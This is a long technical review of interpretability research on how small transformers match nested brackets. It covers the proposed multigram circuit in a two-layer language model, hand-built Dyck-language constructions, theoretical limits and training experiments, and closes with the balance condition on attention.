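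Baker and colleagues describe the match for brackets as less clear than the one for induction. The third component gives the same sign to all three heads that the ablations had linked to bracket-like patterns (0:7, 1:3 and 1:5), but it also includes 1:4, which mainly handles verb phrases. When *Embryology of a Language Model* analysed both layers together, the third component explained 0.58 per cent of the variance and the fourth explained 0.33 per cent, so the paper finds no obvious reason to single out the third.

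The two methods agree about groups of heads but not about individual tokens. Baker and colleagues compared susceptibilities with the effects of ablation for two heads on two kinds of text and found almost no correlation. The agreement about groups is more informative as a result, because the two measures aren't redundant. The lack of correlation also means that susceptibilities don't confirm the lists of phrases that Wang and colleagues assigned to particular heads.

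Susceptibilities did suggest something new, that the multigram heads tend to work against induction. If "the cat" has already appeared in a text, these heads tend to lower the probability of "cat" after the next "the", perhaps because they favour words that commonly follow "the" in general. The average susceptibility of the second-layer multigram heads rose with the length of the preceding text. Baker and colleagues think this may be because longer texts contain more repetition.

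*Embryology of a Language Model* followed these responses through training. Each token had 16 susceptibilities, one per head, and the researchers used UMAP to plot tokens with similar susceptibilities close together. Between steps 9,000 and 17,500, as the induction heads developed, tokens that completed a repeated sequence moved away from the others. The second component's share of the variance among those tokens rose from 2.3 to 6.4 per cent.

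The drawings also showed a group that the ablations had not found, a separate "fin" of spaces and line breaks that followed other spaces. Those after longer runs of spaces tended to lie further out. The researchers suggest that the model has learned to count spaces, perhaps using many heads at once, but they don't yet know how. UMAP can distort distances, but the fin remained under different UMAP settings and appeared in all four training runs. They think it is partly due to the tokenizer, which often turns spaces into separate tokens.

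## How the two layers come to close nested brackets

By the end of training, removing either head 0:7 or head 1:5 worsens the prediction of many of the same closing brackets and quotation marks. Head 0:7 is in the earlier layer, so it may be passing information to 1:5. Wang and colleagues propose that first-layer multigram heads generally come to support second-layer ones, an arrangement they call the multigram circuit. In their account, the heads in each layer learn simple multigrams independently until about the end of LM3, the stage in which previous-token heads develop. The first-layer heads then stop predicting some of those multigrams and begin to support the second-layer heads, which learn to predict more complex ones, such as nested brackets.

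The paper bases its case on four measurements from one training run, two on multigrams in general and two on brackets. It presents most of the results as curves and seldom gives effect sizes in the text.

### Simple multigrams in the first layer

The two-layer model behaves much like a one-layer model until around LM3. Wang and colleagues therefore expected any cooperation between the layers to begin around then, and suspected that it would displace some of the phrases the heads had already stored.

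To look for this, they used the comparison with a one-layer model described earlier, in which the refined learning coefficient is based on the loss

loss = (1/n) Σ_texts (1/(K−1)) Σ_k D_KL(M(t_1 … t_k) ‖ f(t_1 … t_k))

Here M gives the one-layer model's probabilities for the next token and f gives the two-layer model's. The Kullback–Leibler divergence D_KL is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree and generally grows as they differ more.

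Early in training, each head's coefficient was similar under this loss and the ordinary one, but the two began to diverge around LM3. The heads with the largest relative fall included the previous-token, current-token and induction heads, which were still predicting simple multigrams at step 8,500 but had taken on other roles by the end of training. They also included the first-layer multigram heads, which surprised the researchers because ablating those heads still mainly harmed multigram predictions. The researchers concluded that the first-layer heads were losing information about simple multigrams.

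The fall has another possible explanation. The estimate is 30 times the average rise in the loss when random changes disturb a head's weights. If these changes spoil the head's stored phrases and move the model 0.3 further from the one-layer model, the estimate is 9. The head may later also help with nested brackets, which the one-layer model predicts poorly. The same changes would then spoil that skill too, which might bring the models 0.1 closer again. The estimate would fall to 6, even though the head still stored every phrase. The theory behind the estimate also assumes that the weights minimise this loss, but the model was not trained to match the one-layer model.

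Phrases that move from one layer to the other, such as "years ago", are more direct evidence of displacement. Jesse Hoogland, one of the paper's authors, said on the podcast AXRP that the team could verify such moves in a handful of cases (Filan, 2024, episode *38.2*).

### The new role of head 0:7

Head 0:7 changed more clearly than the other first-layer multigram heads. At step 8,500, the end of LM3, 70.1 per cent of the tokens it affected most were n-grams. By the end of training, 9.9 per cent were n-grams and 23.4 per cent were bracket-like. The sorting program could not classify another 61.0 per cent, many of which also looked bracket-like when the researchers read them. Head 1:5 already had the fewest distinct multigrams in its layer at step 8,500, so it had probably begun to specialise before 0:7 changed.

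Wang and colleagues suggest that 0:7 switched to passing information to 1:5 and other second-layer heads. The overlap in affected tokens would also appear if each head raised the logit of the closing bracket independently, without 1:5 using 0:7's output, because removing either head would harm the same predictions. To tell these two explanations apart, researchers have to cut the connection between the heads and leave the rest of the model intact.

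### Flat and nested sentences

Wang and colleagues did this on synthetic sentences with parentheses. In the flat sentences, the parentheses contained ordinary text, and they measured the loss on the closing ")". In the nested sentences, the parentheses contained a quotation, and they measured the loss on the closing "”)". They repeated the test at many points in training.

Replacing the output of head 1:5 with its average raised the loss sharply. Ablating any single second-layer head raises the loss on ordinary text by at most about 0.2, but that figure is an average over all tokens, few of which are closing brackets.

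They then used path patching to test what 1:5 receives from the first layer:

1. They ran the model with all five first-layer multigram heads replaced by their averages, and saved the output of 1:5.
2. They ran the intact model on the same text, but replaced the output of 1:5 with the saved one.
3. They measured the loss on the closing token.

In the second run, the first-layer heads still contribute to the logits directly and through every other second-layer head, so any rise in the loss comes from 1:5 losing what the five heads normally pass to it.

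For nested sentences, the loss rose at about the point in training when the researchers expected the first-layer heads to change roles. For flat sentences, it also rose during LM4, when the induction heads develop, but the effect was small by the end of training. So 1:5 appears to have used the first layer for both kinds of sentence at first, then learned to close flat parentheses without it. The proposed account doesn't explain this temporary dependence.

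This is the strongest evidence for the circuit because it tests a specific connection and because general damage to 1:5 is unlikely to explain the result, given the small final effect on flat sentences. It still has several weaknesses.

Only the nested sentences contain quotation marks. The model's tokenizer splits some quotation marks into fragments that are meaningless on their own. If the synthetic sentences used such marks, 1:5 might need the first layer just to recognise where the quotation begins. Straight quotation marks cause a similar problem, because the same character opens and closes a quotation and only the surrounding text distinguishes the two uses. A flat quotation without parentheses would be a useful control, because if cutting the connection harmed performance on it just as much, nesting would not be the cause.

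The loss also combines two predictions, whether a closing token comes next and which one it is. Suppose the model gives closing tokens a 20 per cent chance in total, with nine-tenths of that on the right one. The right token then has a probability of 0.18, and the loss is 1.7. If cutting the connection halves the chance of every closing token, the loss rises to 2.4, even though the right one still has nine-tenths of the total. The difference between the logits of the right and wrong closing tokens would measure only the prediction of which token it is.

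Finally, the researchers ablated all five heads together, so the test doesn't show how much head 0:7 contributes. The dependence could come mostly from another head, or from several heads that each contribute a little.

### Does the test require a stack?

The label "”)" could refer to one token or two. Baker and colleagues mention that the vocabulary includes composite tokens such as ");", so a single token might close both the quotation and the parentheses.

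If one token closes both openers, a single head can predict it by attending to both. Suppose head 1:5 splits its attention evenly between "(" and "“". Its OV circuit would have an entry of 4 from "(" to every token containing ")", and an entry of 4 from "“" to every token containing "”".

| Next token | From "(" | From "“" | Total added to the logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ) | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| ” | 0 | 2 | 2 |
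| ”) | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The composite token gets the largest increase without any record of which mark opened first.

If the label refers to two tokens, the model first has to predict "”", which it can do by attending to the most recent opener. It then has to predict ")", but the most recent opener is still "“", which is the wrong one. Because the current token is now "”", a head can learn to attend from a closing quotation mark to "(" instead of "“". This requires two suitable entries in the head's QK table and doesn't depend on the first layer.

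A single layer could therefore close these sentences in principle, if it can recognise the quotation marks. The path-patching result is evidence that this model uses its first layer on them, but not that the task requires two layers.

### Composition scores

The fourth measurement is K-composition, which compares what a first-layer head can write with what a second-layer head's keys can read. The scores between the two groups of multigram heads fell during LM2 and began to rise during LM4. During that same stage, the scores between first-layer multigram heads and the induction heads began to fall.

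| First-layer head | Approximate top of the plotted range |
|---|---|
| multigram heads | 0.08 |
| previous-token heads | 0.15 |
| current-token head 0:5 | 0.2 |

Two unrelated matrices in a stream of width d have an expected score of about 1/√d, which is 0.0625 for this model's width of 256. Elhage and colleagues subtracted this random level from their scores, but the formula given by Wang and colleagues doesn't subtract it. The scores between multigram heads therefore stay close to what chance would produce, and the evidence is in how they change over time.

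The change also extends beyond brackets. For each first-layer multigram head, the scores with all the second-layer multigram heads moved closely together. Those heads include 1:0, which mainly handles prices and phrases such as "years ago". This fits the idea of a general multigram circuit, but the researchers tested its effect on predictions only for brackets. The joint movement could also come from a broad change in what the first-layer heads write.

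Head 0:5's composition with the second-layer multigram heads rose steeply towards the end of LM4 and fell just as steeply early in LM5. Wang and colleagues think the head may help predict bracket-like patterns, but they left it intact in the path-patching test, so the test doesn't rule out a bracket circuit that includes 0:5.

### What head 1:5 would need at "( a [ b ] c"

The string "( a [ b ] c" is a harder test because ordinary text follows the inner pair. The next closing bracket must be ")", but the current token "c" doesn't indicate that a square bracket has just closed.

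Suppose head 1:5 raises ")" when it attends to "(" and "]" when it attends to "[". Given only the tokens and their positions, it might assign a score of 4 to "(" and a score of 5 to "[", because "[" is more recent. If we ignore the other tokens, "[" receives 73 per cent of the attention and the head favours "]". Information from the first layer could lower the score of "[" by 3, which would give "(" 88 per cent of the attention and make the head favour ")".

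No head can mark the "[" as closed, because each position attends only to itself and earlier positions. The vector at "[" depends on positions 1 to 3, and the "]" comes at position 5. The key at "[" can therefore record how deeply the bracket is nested, but not whether it is closed later.

The information that "[" is closed must therefore enter at position 5 or 6. Head 1:5 could receive it through its query at "c", or by attending to "]" and reading what is stored there. Here are five possible mechanisms, none of which Wang and colleagues tested:

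- **Latest opener.** Head 1:5 attends to the most recent opening bracket and predicts its partner.
- **Subtraction.** Head 1:5 subtracts closers from openers of each type, with more weight on recent tokens, as in the one-layer example.
- **A note about the last closer.** At "c", a first-layer head records that a square bracket closed recently. This changes the query of 1:5, so that it avoids "[".
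- **A relay.** At "]", a first-layer head attends to an opener of a different type, in this case "(", and copies it there. Head 1:5 then attends to "]" and reads the copy.
- **Depth matching.** First-layer heads record the nesting depth at every position. Head 1:5 attends to the latest opener whose depth equals the depth at the current token.

The first two options don't need the first layer. The note works through Q-composition, the relay mainly through V-composition, and depth matching through both Q- and K-composition. Wang and colleagues define scores for all three kinds of composition but present only those for K-composition, so readers can't use the published scores to distinguish between these options.

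On the tokens it affects most, head 1:5 mostly attends to the matching opener, which fits depth matching or the note better than subtraction or the relay. But the paper doesn't report where 1:5 attends after a completed inner pair, the only situation in which the matching opener and the latest opener differ. Head 0:7 spreads its attention widely, as a head that counts brackets would.

Counting by averaging doesn't produce usable depths directly, though, because it gives the depth divided by the number of tokens so far.

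| Position | Token | Depth | Output of an averaging head |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ( | 1 | 1.00 |
| 3 | [ | 2 | 0.67 |
| 6 | c | 1 | 0.17 |

The output at "c" is closer to the output at "[" than to the output at "(", although "c" and "(" have the same depth. The model would have to correct for position to match depths, and it has no MLP to do this.

### Experiments that could separate the mechanisms

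In a second example, "[ a ( b ( c ) d", the next closing bracket must be ")", because the first round bracket is still open. The note, the relay and subtraction all fail here. The note makes 1:5 avoid all round brackets. The relay copies "[" because it selects an opener of a different type. With subtraction, the completed pair leaves a negative remainder, as described earlier.

Researchers could also run the model on "( a [ b ] c" and replace what the first-layer heads pass to 1:5 from a single position with the corresponding output from "[ a ( b ) c". The two strings have the same depth at every position but need different closing brackets.

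| Mechanism | Prediction for "( a [ b ] c" | Prediction for "[ a ( b ( c ) d" | Swap that changes the prediction for the first string |
|---|---|---|---|
| latest opener | ] (wrong) | ) | none |
| subtraction | ) | ] (wrong) | none |
| note about the last closer | ) | ] (wrong) | at position 6 |
| relay | ) | ] (wrong) | at position 5 |
| depth matching | ) | ) | none |

Depth matching is the only one of the five mechanisms that gets both strings right. To test it, researchers could take the first-layer outputs at "c" in "( a [ b e c", where the depth is 2, and copy them into the original string. The prediction should then shift from ")" towards "]". They could also repeat the path-patching test separately for the query, key and value of 1:5, and for one first-layer head at a time, to see which connections carry the information. The model may combine several of these mechanisms, in which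 case the swaps would have only partial effects.

The published results don't rule out the latest-opener rule. The path-patching result suggests that 1:5 does more than follow this rule on nested sentences, since the rule doesn't require the first layer. But 1:5 could still follow the rule if it uses the first layer only to recognise quotation marks. A single test on "( a [ b ] c" would settle much of this, because the rule predicts "]" there instead of the correct ")".

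### Is this the first such circuit?

Wang and colleagues write that, as far as they know, they are the first to discover "a circuit recognizing a nested Dyck language" in a transformer trained on natural language. The earlier studies of Dyck languages they cite are theoretical or use models trained on artificial strings. They also note that other researchers had already found syntactic structure in transformers trained on ordinary text. Those findings concerned what can be read from a model's internal vectors, so they don't contradict the claim to have found the first such circuit.

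However, the wording is stronger than the evidence. A system that recognises a Dyck language must accept every correctly nested string and reject all others. The published test covers one sentence format, with a quotation inside parentheses, and measures how much the loss changes, not how often the model picks the right closing token. The researchers also didn't test whether the proposed circuit is sufficient, for instance by corrupting everything outside it. The training text included computer code, so the model could have learned about nesting from that.

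The evidence better supports a narrower claim, that in one small model a head that closes brackets depends on first-layer heads more for a quotation inside parentheses than for parentheses alone. The paper's main text describes the results only as suggesting coordination, but the caption of the bracket experiment states that the circuit "enables nested bracket-matching".

Hoogland went further in the interview with Filan and called the circuit "every bit as fundamental as the induction circuit", but also said, "We still don't fully understand this model". The evidence for induction heads is much broader. It includes results from dozens of models, a change to the architecture that let one-layer models learn from context, and a detailed account of what each head computes. For the multigram circuit, nobody has described what the first-layer heads write or how 1:5 uses it. Wang and colleagues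 mention a hand-written algorithm for recognising Dyck languages but did not examine whether these heads do anything similar.

### Depth, bracket types and other training runs

The nested sentences appear to go only two levels deep, and they combine one type of bracket with quotation marks. The ablations on ordinary text also link head 1:5 to square and curly brackets, but Wang and colleagues don't report a test that mixes these types or nests them more deeply. So it is unclear whether performance would decline gradually with each added level or fail as soon as a shortcut stopped working.

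For the three other training runs, the paper reports only learning coefficients and doesn't repeat the nested-bracket test.

The first version, released by Wang and colleagues in October 2024, already contained all four pieces of evidence. The version published at the 2025 ICLR conference adds an analysis of a larger model, Pythia-70M, but only of its induction circuit.

Later work on the two-layer model doesn't separate flat from nested brackets either. Baker and colleagues put all closing brackets in one category, regardless of depth. In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang and colleagues use a category that also includes opening brackets. In their plots, these tokens lie near the end where heads in both layers tend to support the prediction. This suggests that predicting brackets involves more of the model than heads 0:7 and 1:5, but it doesn't show which heads matter for nesting. Researchers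 could repeat the path-patching test on the three other models, which are already trained.

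## Transformers built by hand to match brackets

Depth matching was the only one of the five mechanisms proposed for "( a [ b ] c" that also closed the harder string correctly. *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages* (Yao, Peng and colleagues, 2021) shows how to build depth matching into a two-layer transformer by choosing its weights. It also describes a deeper network that cancels bracket pairs from the inside out. These constructions prove that suitable weights exist and give researchers specific circuits to look for, but they don't show that training finds those weights.

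### Why brackets stand for nesting

Chomsky and Schützenberger proved that any context-free language can be produced from strings of matched brackets by filtering the strings and then rewriting the ones that remain. This makes bracket strings a test case for nesting in general.

Palindromes such as "abba", for example, can be made from matched strings of two types of bracket. A filter keeps only the strings in which no opening bracket follows a closing one, so "( [ ] )" stays and "( ) [ ]" is removed. Replacing every round bracket with "a" and every square bracket with "b" then turns "( [ ] )" into "abba". The filter needs to track only whether a closing bracket has appeared, because the bracket matching already pairs the first letter with the last at any distance.

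The theorem doesn't mean that a model which matches brackets can handle every context-free language. Nothing marks the middle of the palindrome "abba", so a model reading from left to right can't tell whether the second "b" closes a pair or opens a new one. Straight quotation marks cause the same difficulty.

English clauses nest too. In "Laws the lawmaker writes and revises pass", an example from Yao and colleagues, a second subject and its verbs stand between "Laws" and its verb "pass". Yao and colleagues cite evidence that this kind of embedding rarely goes deeper than three levels, so they study Dyck-k strings whose depth never exceeds some limit D.

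### Cancelling pairs from the inside out

The first construction checks whether a complete string is correctly nested. At each position it stores the bracket's type, whether it opens or closes, its position divided by the length of the string, and two bits that record a match or an error. Each of the first D layers does the following:

1. One head attends to the nearest unmatched bracket on the left, and another to the nearest unmatched bracket on the right. A third copies the current position's own vector.
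2. A feed-forward block compares these brackets. If an opening bracket has a closing bracket of the same type on its right, the block sets its match bit. If the types differ, it sets the error bit. It treats closing brackets the same way, looking left.

A final layer searches for any error or unmatched bracket and accepts the string if it finds none.

In "( [ ] )", the first layer matches "[" with "]". In the second layer, a head must match the last bracket with the one at position 1. The head gives each earlier position j a score of j/n − m, where n is the length of the string and m is 1 if the bracket at j is already matched and 0 if it isn't.

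| Position | Bracket | Already matched? | Score from position 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ( | no | 0.17 |
| 2 | [ | yes | −0.67 |
| 3 | ] | yes | −0.50 |
| 4 | ( | yes | −0.33 |
| 5 | ) | yes | −0.17 |

Unmatched brackets always score above zero and matched ones never do, so the head skips closed groups of any length. Counting each bracket type separately would accept the crossed string "( [ ) ]", but this construction rejects it because the first layer finds "[" next to ")".

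Each layer removes one level of nesting, so D layers match every bracket in a valid string nested at most D levels deep. One more layer does the final check, for a total of D + 1. The heads use hard attention.

An ordinary language model can't use this method directly, because its heads attend only to earlier tokens and can't mark an opening bracket as closed. Yao and colleagues also describe a version that predicts the next bracket, but its heads still attend in both directions within the text so far, so it would have to recompute its earlier vectors whenever a token arrived.

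*The Transformer Cookbook*, a collection of hand-built transformer components, includes a version for one bracket type and a maximum depth of two. Opening brackets have a value of +1 and closing brackets −1. Each bracket also has an "active" bit that starts at 1. The table traces the string "( )", using 0 for a missing neighbour.

| Operation | 1: ( | 2: ( | 3: ) | 4: ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| heads fetch the values to the left and right | 0, +1 | +1, −1 | +1, −1 | −1, 0 |
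| feed-forward block updates the active bit | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| heads fetch the nearest active values | 0, −1 | +1, −1 | +1, −1 | +1, 0 |
| feed-forward block updates the active bit again | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All the bits are now zero, so the string is valid. In a string nested three levels deep, the outermost pair would still be active. To handle more bracket types and deeper nesting, the model gives each type its own number and repeats the second search.

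The formula printed for that search has a sign error. It scores position j as j/n − (a − 1), where a is the active bit, so cancelled brackets gain a point when they should lose one. At the last bracket in the example, the three earlier positions score 0.25, 1.5 and 1.75, so the head would attend to the cancelled bracket at position 3 instead of the opening bracket at position 1. The score from Yao and colleagues has the right sign.

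*An Algebra of Transformers* (Wang, Wang and Kang, October 2026) presents a formal verification of this construction. It uses process algebra, a notation that describes a system as a series of actions, to prove that the network reads a string, outputs its final active bits and then waits for the next input. The proof assumes that each search finds the right bracket, and the paper reprints the faulty formula. The proof therefore shows that the operations fit together if each one works as described, but not that the printed weights carry them out. The test for all zeros also takes place outside the network.

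### Matching depths in two layers

The second construction reads from left to right and predicts which tokens can come next. Its first layer uses the averaging head described earlier, which outputs d/i at position i, where d is the nesting depth. Yao and colleagues study strings that contain only brackets. The example below also includes letters, which are given a value of 0.

Positions at the same depth still get different outputs. A feed-forward block solves this by forming the pair

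((D + 2 − d)/i, d/i)

and rescaling it to length 1. Both numbers contain the factor 1/i, so rescaling removes it and leaves a direction u that depends only on the depth. The block also needs 1/i as an input, which another head or the position encoding can supply.

In the second layer, the head at position i gives position j the score

20D² (u_i · u_j) + j/n + 2o_j

where o_j is 1 for an opening bracket and 0 for anything else. The first term favours positions at the same depth, the second favours recent ones, and the third favours opening brackets. For "( a [ b ] c" with D = 2, the calculation gives:

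| Position | Token | Depth | d/i | Direction u | Score from "c" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ( | 1 | 1.00 | (0.95, 0.32) | 82.2 |
| 2 | a | 1 | 0.50 | (0.95, 0.32) | 80.3 |
| 3 | [ | 2 | 0.67 | (0.71, 0.71) | 74.1 |
| 4 | b | 2 | 0.50 | (0.71, 0.71) | 72.2 |
| 5 | ] | 1 | 0.20 | (0.95, 0.32) | 80.8 |
| 6 | c | 1 | 0.17 | (0.95, 0.32) | 81.0 |

The averages at "a" and "b" are the same although the depths differ, but the rescaled directions separate them. The round bracket gets the highest score, so the head copies its type. A last feed-forward block then lists the legal brackets, which are ")" and either opening bracket, since the depth is below the limit.

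The latest opening bracket at the current depth is always the top of the stack, because a new bracket can open at that depth only after any earlier one at the same depth has closed. In "[ a ( b ( c ) d", the opening brackets have depths 1, 2 and 3, and the current depth is 2. The head therefore picks the first round bracket and correctly predicts ")".

Yao and colleagues call this a soft-attention network, but the head in the second layer uses hard attention. With ordinary softmax, the scores in the table would put only 58 per cent of the weight on "(". The problem is worse in long texts, because the scores of two opening brackets at the same depth differ only in the term j/n. If the brackets are ten tokens apart in a text of 1,000, their scores differ by 0.01 and softmax nearly averages their types. Multiplying the scores by a factor that grows slightly faster than the length of the text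 would fix this. Yao and colleagues note that this lets softmax imitate hard attention in their first construction.

The vectors only need to store the bracket type, which takes about 7 bits for 128 types, and a few other numbers. Their size doesn't grow with the depth limit because a transformer can look back at earlier brackets. A recurrent network reads one token at a time and keeps a running summary, which has to hold the whole stack of open brackets. It therefore needs memory proportional to D log k, where D is the depth limit and k is the number of bracket types.

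### What attention leaves to the other parts

| Construction | Attention | Feed-forward blocks | Normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| cancelling pairs, including the depth-two version | finds neighbouring or unmatched brackets | compare brackets and update the bits | none |
| matching depths | averages the bracket values, then finds the right opening bracket | convert averages into directions, then list the legal tokens | inside the first feed-forward block |

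The two-layer model of natural text has no feed-forward blocks, so it can't implement either construction as published. Depth matching could work without its last feed-forward block, because a head's OV circuit can raise the logit of the closing bracket directly. Making the depths comparable is harder, because standard normalisation rescales the whole residual stream, including the token's embedding, and so would not cancel the factor 1/i.

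An attention-only model could get around that factor in texts of limited length. Suppose a start token has an attention score of ln 100,000 and every other token scores 0. Each ordinary token then gets a weight of 1/(100,000 + i), which changes by only about 1 per cent over the first 1,000 tokens, so the head's output is almost proportional to the depth. But if the second layer's keys contain only this output, its scores rise or fall steadily with depth and can't peak at a middle level. The score −(d_i − d_j)² would peak in the right place, but it needs the square of each depth, which averaging doesn't provide. Yao and colleagues' directions work because the dot product of two directions is highest when they are equal.

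Even a single bracket type can require a nonlinear step. The string "( ) ) (" has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, but the third bracket closes nothing. The *Cookbook* describes a two-layer network that detects such errors at any nesting depth. Its first layer computes d/i, where d is the number of opening brackets minus closing brackets up to position i. Here the values are 1, 0, −1/3 and 0. A feed-forward block replaces each value with max(0, −d/i), so only the error at position 3 remains, and the second layer averages the results. Without that block, the average would be positive, as it is for the valid string "( )". In a string of length n, the error signal can be as small as 1/n², so no fixed threshold works at every length.

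These constructions show that transformers with feed-forward blocks can match nested brackets. They don't show whether attention alone can do it.

### Limits, and the assumptions behind them

In 2020 Michael Hahn proved two limits that seem to conflict with these constructions. As Yao and colleagues explain, he showed that no hard-attention transformer can recognise correctly nested strings of unlimited depth and length, even with one type of bracket. He also proved that a soft-attention transformer can't reach the best possible loss, under a condition on how strongly the network can magnify small changes.

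The second limit arises because one bracket can determine which closing bracket is legal, but a single token loses influence as the text gets longer. If attention scores stay within a fixed range, no token can keep a large share of the attention. In the induction example, a score of 10 was enough for "Quent" to dominate a text of 1,000 tokens, but in a text of a million it would get only 2 per cent. Changing that token then barely changes the head's output, and a network with limited magnification can't recover the difference.

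Normalisation can avoid this limit because it can magnify a signal by an arbitrarily large factor. In the depth construction, the signal shrinks in proportion to 1/i, and normalisation multiplies it by a factor that grows with i.

In *Theoretical Analysis of Hierarchical Language Recognition and Generation by Transformers without Positional Encoding*, Hayakawa and Sato (2025) found a way to do without position encodings as well. The table below compares the results.

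| Attention | Maximum depth | Other conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| hard | none | any precision | can't recognise even one bracket type (Hahn) |
| soft | none | limited magnification | can't reach the best loss (Hahn) |
| hard | 2 | precision grows more slowly than log n | can't recognise the strings (Yao and colleagues) |
| hard | D | positions encoded as i/n, precision grows like log n | D + 1 layers recognise them (Yao and colleagues) |
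| soft, then hard | D | the same, with normalisation | two layers generate them (Yao and colleagues) |
| soft, then hard | none | the same, with extra position inputs | two layers generate them (Yao and colleagues) |
| causal | none | start token and normalisation, no position encoding | three layers generate and five recognise them (Hayakawa and Sato) |

Hahn's hard-attention proof relies on strings whose depth grows with their length, so it doesn't apply when depth is limited. Yao and colleagues' impossibility result holds even at depth 2, but only for networks with too few bits of precision to give every position a different code. Few bits are needed, since 10 can distinguish about 1,000 positions and 20 about a million.

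The two-layer construction can work without a depth limit, but the directions for neighbouring depths then move closer together as the number of possible depths grows, so the network has to amplify smaller differences. It also needs the text's length as an input. Yao and colleagues doubt that training would find this version.

Hayakawa and Sato get position information from the start token. If every token has the same attention score, the start token receives half the attention at the first ordinary token and one seventh at the sixth. The first layer uses this falling share to compute a substitute for the position encoding. The second layer computes the depth, and the third finds the latest opening bracket at that depth, as in Yao and colleagues' network. Both teams place normalisation inside the feed-forward blocks.

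Recognition takes two more layers because the network also has to verify every earlier closing bracket. A closing bracket leaves the depth one lower than its partner did, so an extra layer computes d + 1 for the comparison. The fourth layer checks each bracket, assuming everything before it was valid. The fifth confirms that every check succeeded and that the final depth is zero.

Hayakawa and Sato also studied strings in which brackets of different types may cross, such as "( [ ) ]". Three layers are enough to recognise these strings, but predicting the next bracket requires a much wider network when there are many types. Proper nesting allows only one closing bracket at a time, but here any type with an open bracket could close next, and the network needs a wide vector to keep track of them all.

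### What training finds

Yao and colleagues trained two-layer transformers, with feed-forward blocks, on 16 combinations of bracket types and depth limits. On strings of the same lengths as in training, the models chose the right closing bracket more than 99.9 per cent of the time. On strings up to twice as long, accuracy stayed above 94 per cent. An answer counted as correct if the right type had more than 80 per cent of the probability given to closing brackets, so the score does not depend on how much probability the model gave to closing brackets overall.

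In a separate test with eight bracket types and a depth limit of ten, models that encoded position as a single steadily increasing number, as the constructions do, stayed near-perfect on strings longer than those seen in training. Models using either of two standard encodings worked on lengths seen in training but failed on longer strings.

The experiments in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, published in October 2026, used a stricter criterion. A string counted as correct only if the model listed exactly the legal next tokens at every position. The researchers trained four-layer transformers on strings with one or two bracket types, with nesting depth limited to four, limited to eight or unlimited. These models also had feed-forward blocks and normalisation. A setting counted as solved if at least one of five training runs got 90 per cent of new strings right.

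The researchers compared the results with six theories that make predictions about brackets. Three assume hard attention, and one assumes attention can only count earlier tokens. The other two treat transformers as circuits or as networks of communicating computers, and put looser limits on what a transformer can do. "Easy" means a theory predicts success at every length.

| Types, depth limit | Hard-attention theories | Counting theory | Looser theories | Solved at training length | Solved at longer lengths |
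|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| one, 4 | easy | easy | easy | up to 256 pairs | no |
| two, 4 | easy | easy | easy | up to 256 pairs | no |
| one, none | hard | easy | easy | up to 64 pairs | up to 256 pairs, in one run |
| two, none | hard | hard | easy | up to 64 pairs | no |

The paper's main comparison leaves out the limit of eight. For the last column, the researchers trained models on strings of 8 to 32 pairs and required success at every tested length up to 256. They ran each of 27 combinations of model size and position encoding five times.

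The hard-attention theories correctly predicted all four results at the training length, but perhaps for the wrong reason. Transformers with soft attention can represent solutions for unlimited depth, so the researchers suspect that such solutions are hard to learn. Random strings without a depth limit also get deeper as they get longer, typically reaching a depth of about 13 at 64 pairs and 27 at 256, so the models had to distinguish many more depths.

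The failures on longer strings don't contradict the results of Yao and colleagues, who tested at most twice the training length, not eight times, and scored individual closing brackets. A string of 256 pairs requires 513 correct lists in a row, so a model that gets 99.9 per cent of lists right would complete only about 60 per cent of such strings if its errors were independent.

The only success on much longer strings came with unlimited depth, which is in one respect the simpler task. With one bracket type and no limit, an opening bracket is always legal and a closing bracket is legal whenever the depth is above zero, so the sign of d/i is enough to determine which brackets are legal at any length. With a limit of four, the model also has to distinguish depth 3 from depth 4, which it can't do from d/i alone. The successful model had a start token and no position encoding, as Hayakawa and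 Sato assumed in their proofs.

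## Two-layer models trained on bracket strings: what their attention shows

In the depth-matching construction by Yao and colleagues, the second layer attends to the top of the stack, which is the most recent opening bracket that hasn't been closed. If trained models had this "stack-like" attention, we could almost read the algorithm from a plot of their attention weights. Ebrahimi, Gelda and Zhang (2020), in *How Can Self-Attention Networks Recognize Dyck-n Languages?*, trained transformers on bracket strings and described the attention maps as compatible with a stack-based recogniser. Their models needed a start token. On long strings with two bracket types, they reached 58.82 per cent accuracy with the token and failed completely without it.

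Two later studies reach different conclusions about how typical this is. In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) proved that a model can match brackets without stack-like attention and found that small trained models usually do so. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) found second-layer heads that attend almost entirely to the top of the stack, and showed that the model's predictions depend on this attention.

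### Why matched brackets must cancel

Wen and colleagues analyse a two-layer transformer whose first layer passes on only the type and depth of each bracket. They ask what the second layer must do to predict the next closing bracket in strings of any length. If the last token is an opening bracket, that token already determines the answer, so the hard cases are strings that end with a closing bracket.

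In "( [ ]", the next closing bracket must be ")". At the final "]", the head's output is o + m, where o comes from the start token and the open "(" together, and m comes from the matched pair "[ ]". If the pair is repeated, as in "( [ ] [ ] [ ]", every copy contributes the same m because the first layer doesn't record position, so n copies give o + nm. The model then rescales this vector to length 1, which also cancels the division in softmax.

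If the string starts with "[" instead of "(", only o changes. The table uses invented numbers, with o = (1, 0) for an open round bracket, o = (−1, 0) for an open square one, and m = (0, 0.5).

| Completed pairs | Rescaled output if "(" is open | Rescaled output if "[" is open |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.89, 0.45) | (−0.89, 0.45) |
| 10 | (0.20, 0.98) | (−0.20, 0.98) |
| 100 | (0.02, 1.00) | (−0.02, 1.00) |

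With enough pairs, the two outputs become almost identical, although one string needs ")" and the other "]". This can be avoided at every length only if m is zero, a requirement that Wen and colleagues call the balance condition. Their argument resembles the pumping lemma, a technique that repeats part of a string until a machine with limited memory fails.

Before softmax divides by the total, a token with score s has weight e^s. The condition for a matching pair is therefore

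e^(s_open) v_open + e^(s_close) v_close = 0

The two values must point in opposite directions, and the ratio of the two weights must stay the same wherever the head attends from. In terms of the weights,

(x_open − x_close)ᵀ W_Kᵀ W_Q (x_a − x_b) = 0

Here x_open and x_close are the first-layer vectors of the pair, and x_a and x_b are those of any two closing brackets that the head might attend from.

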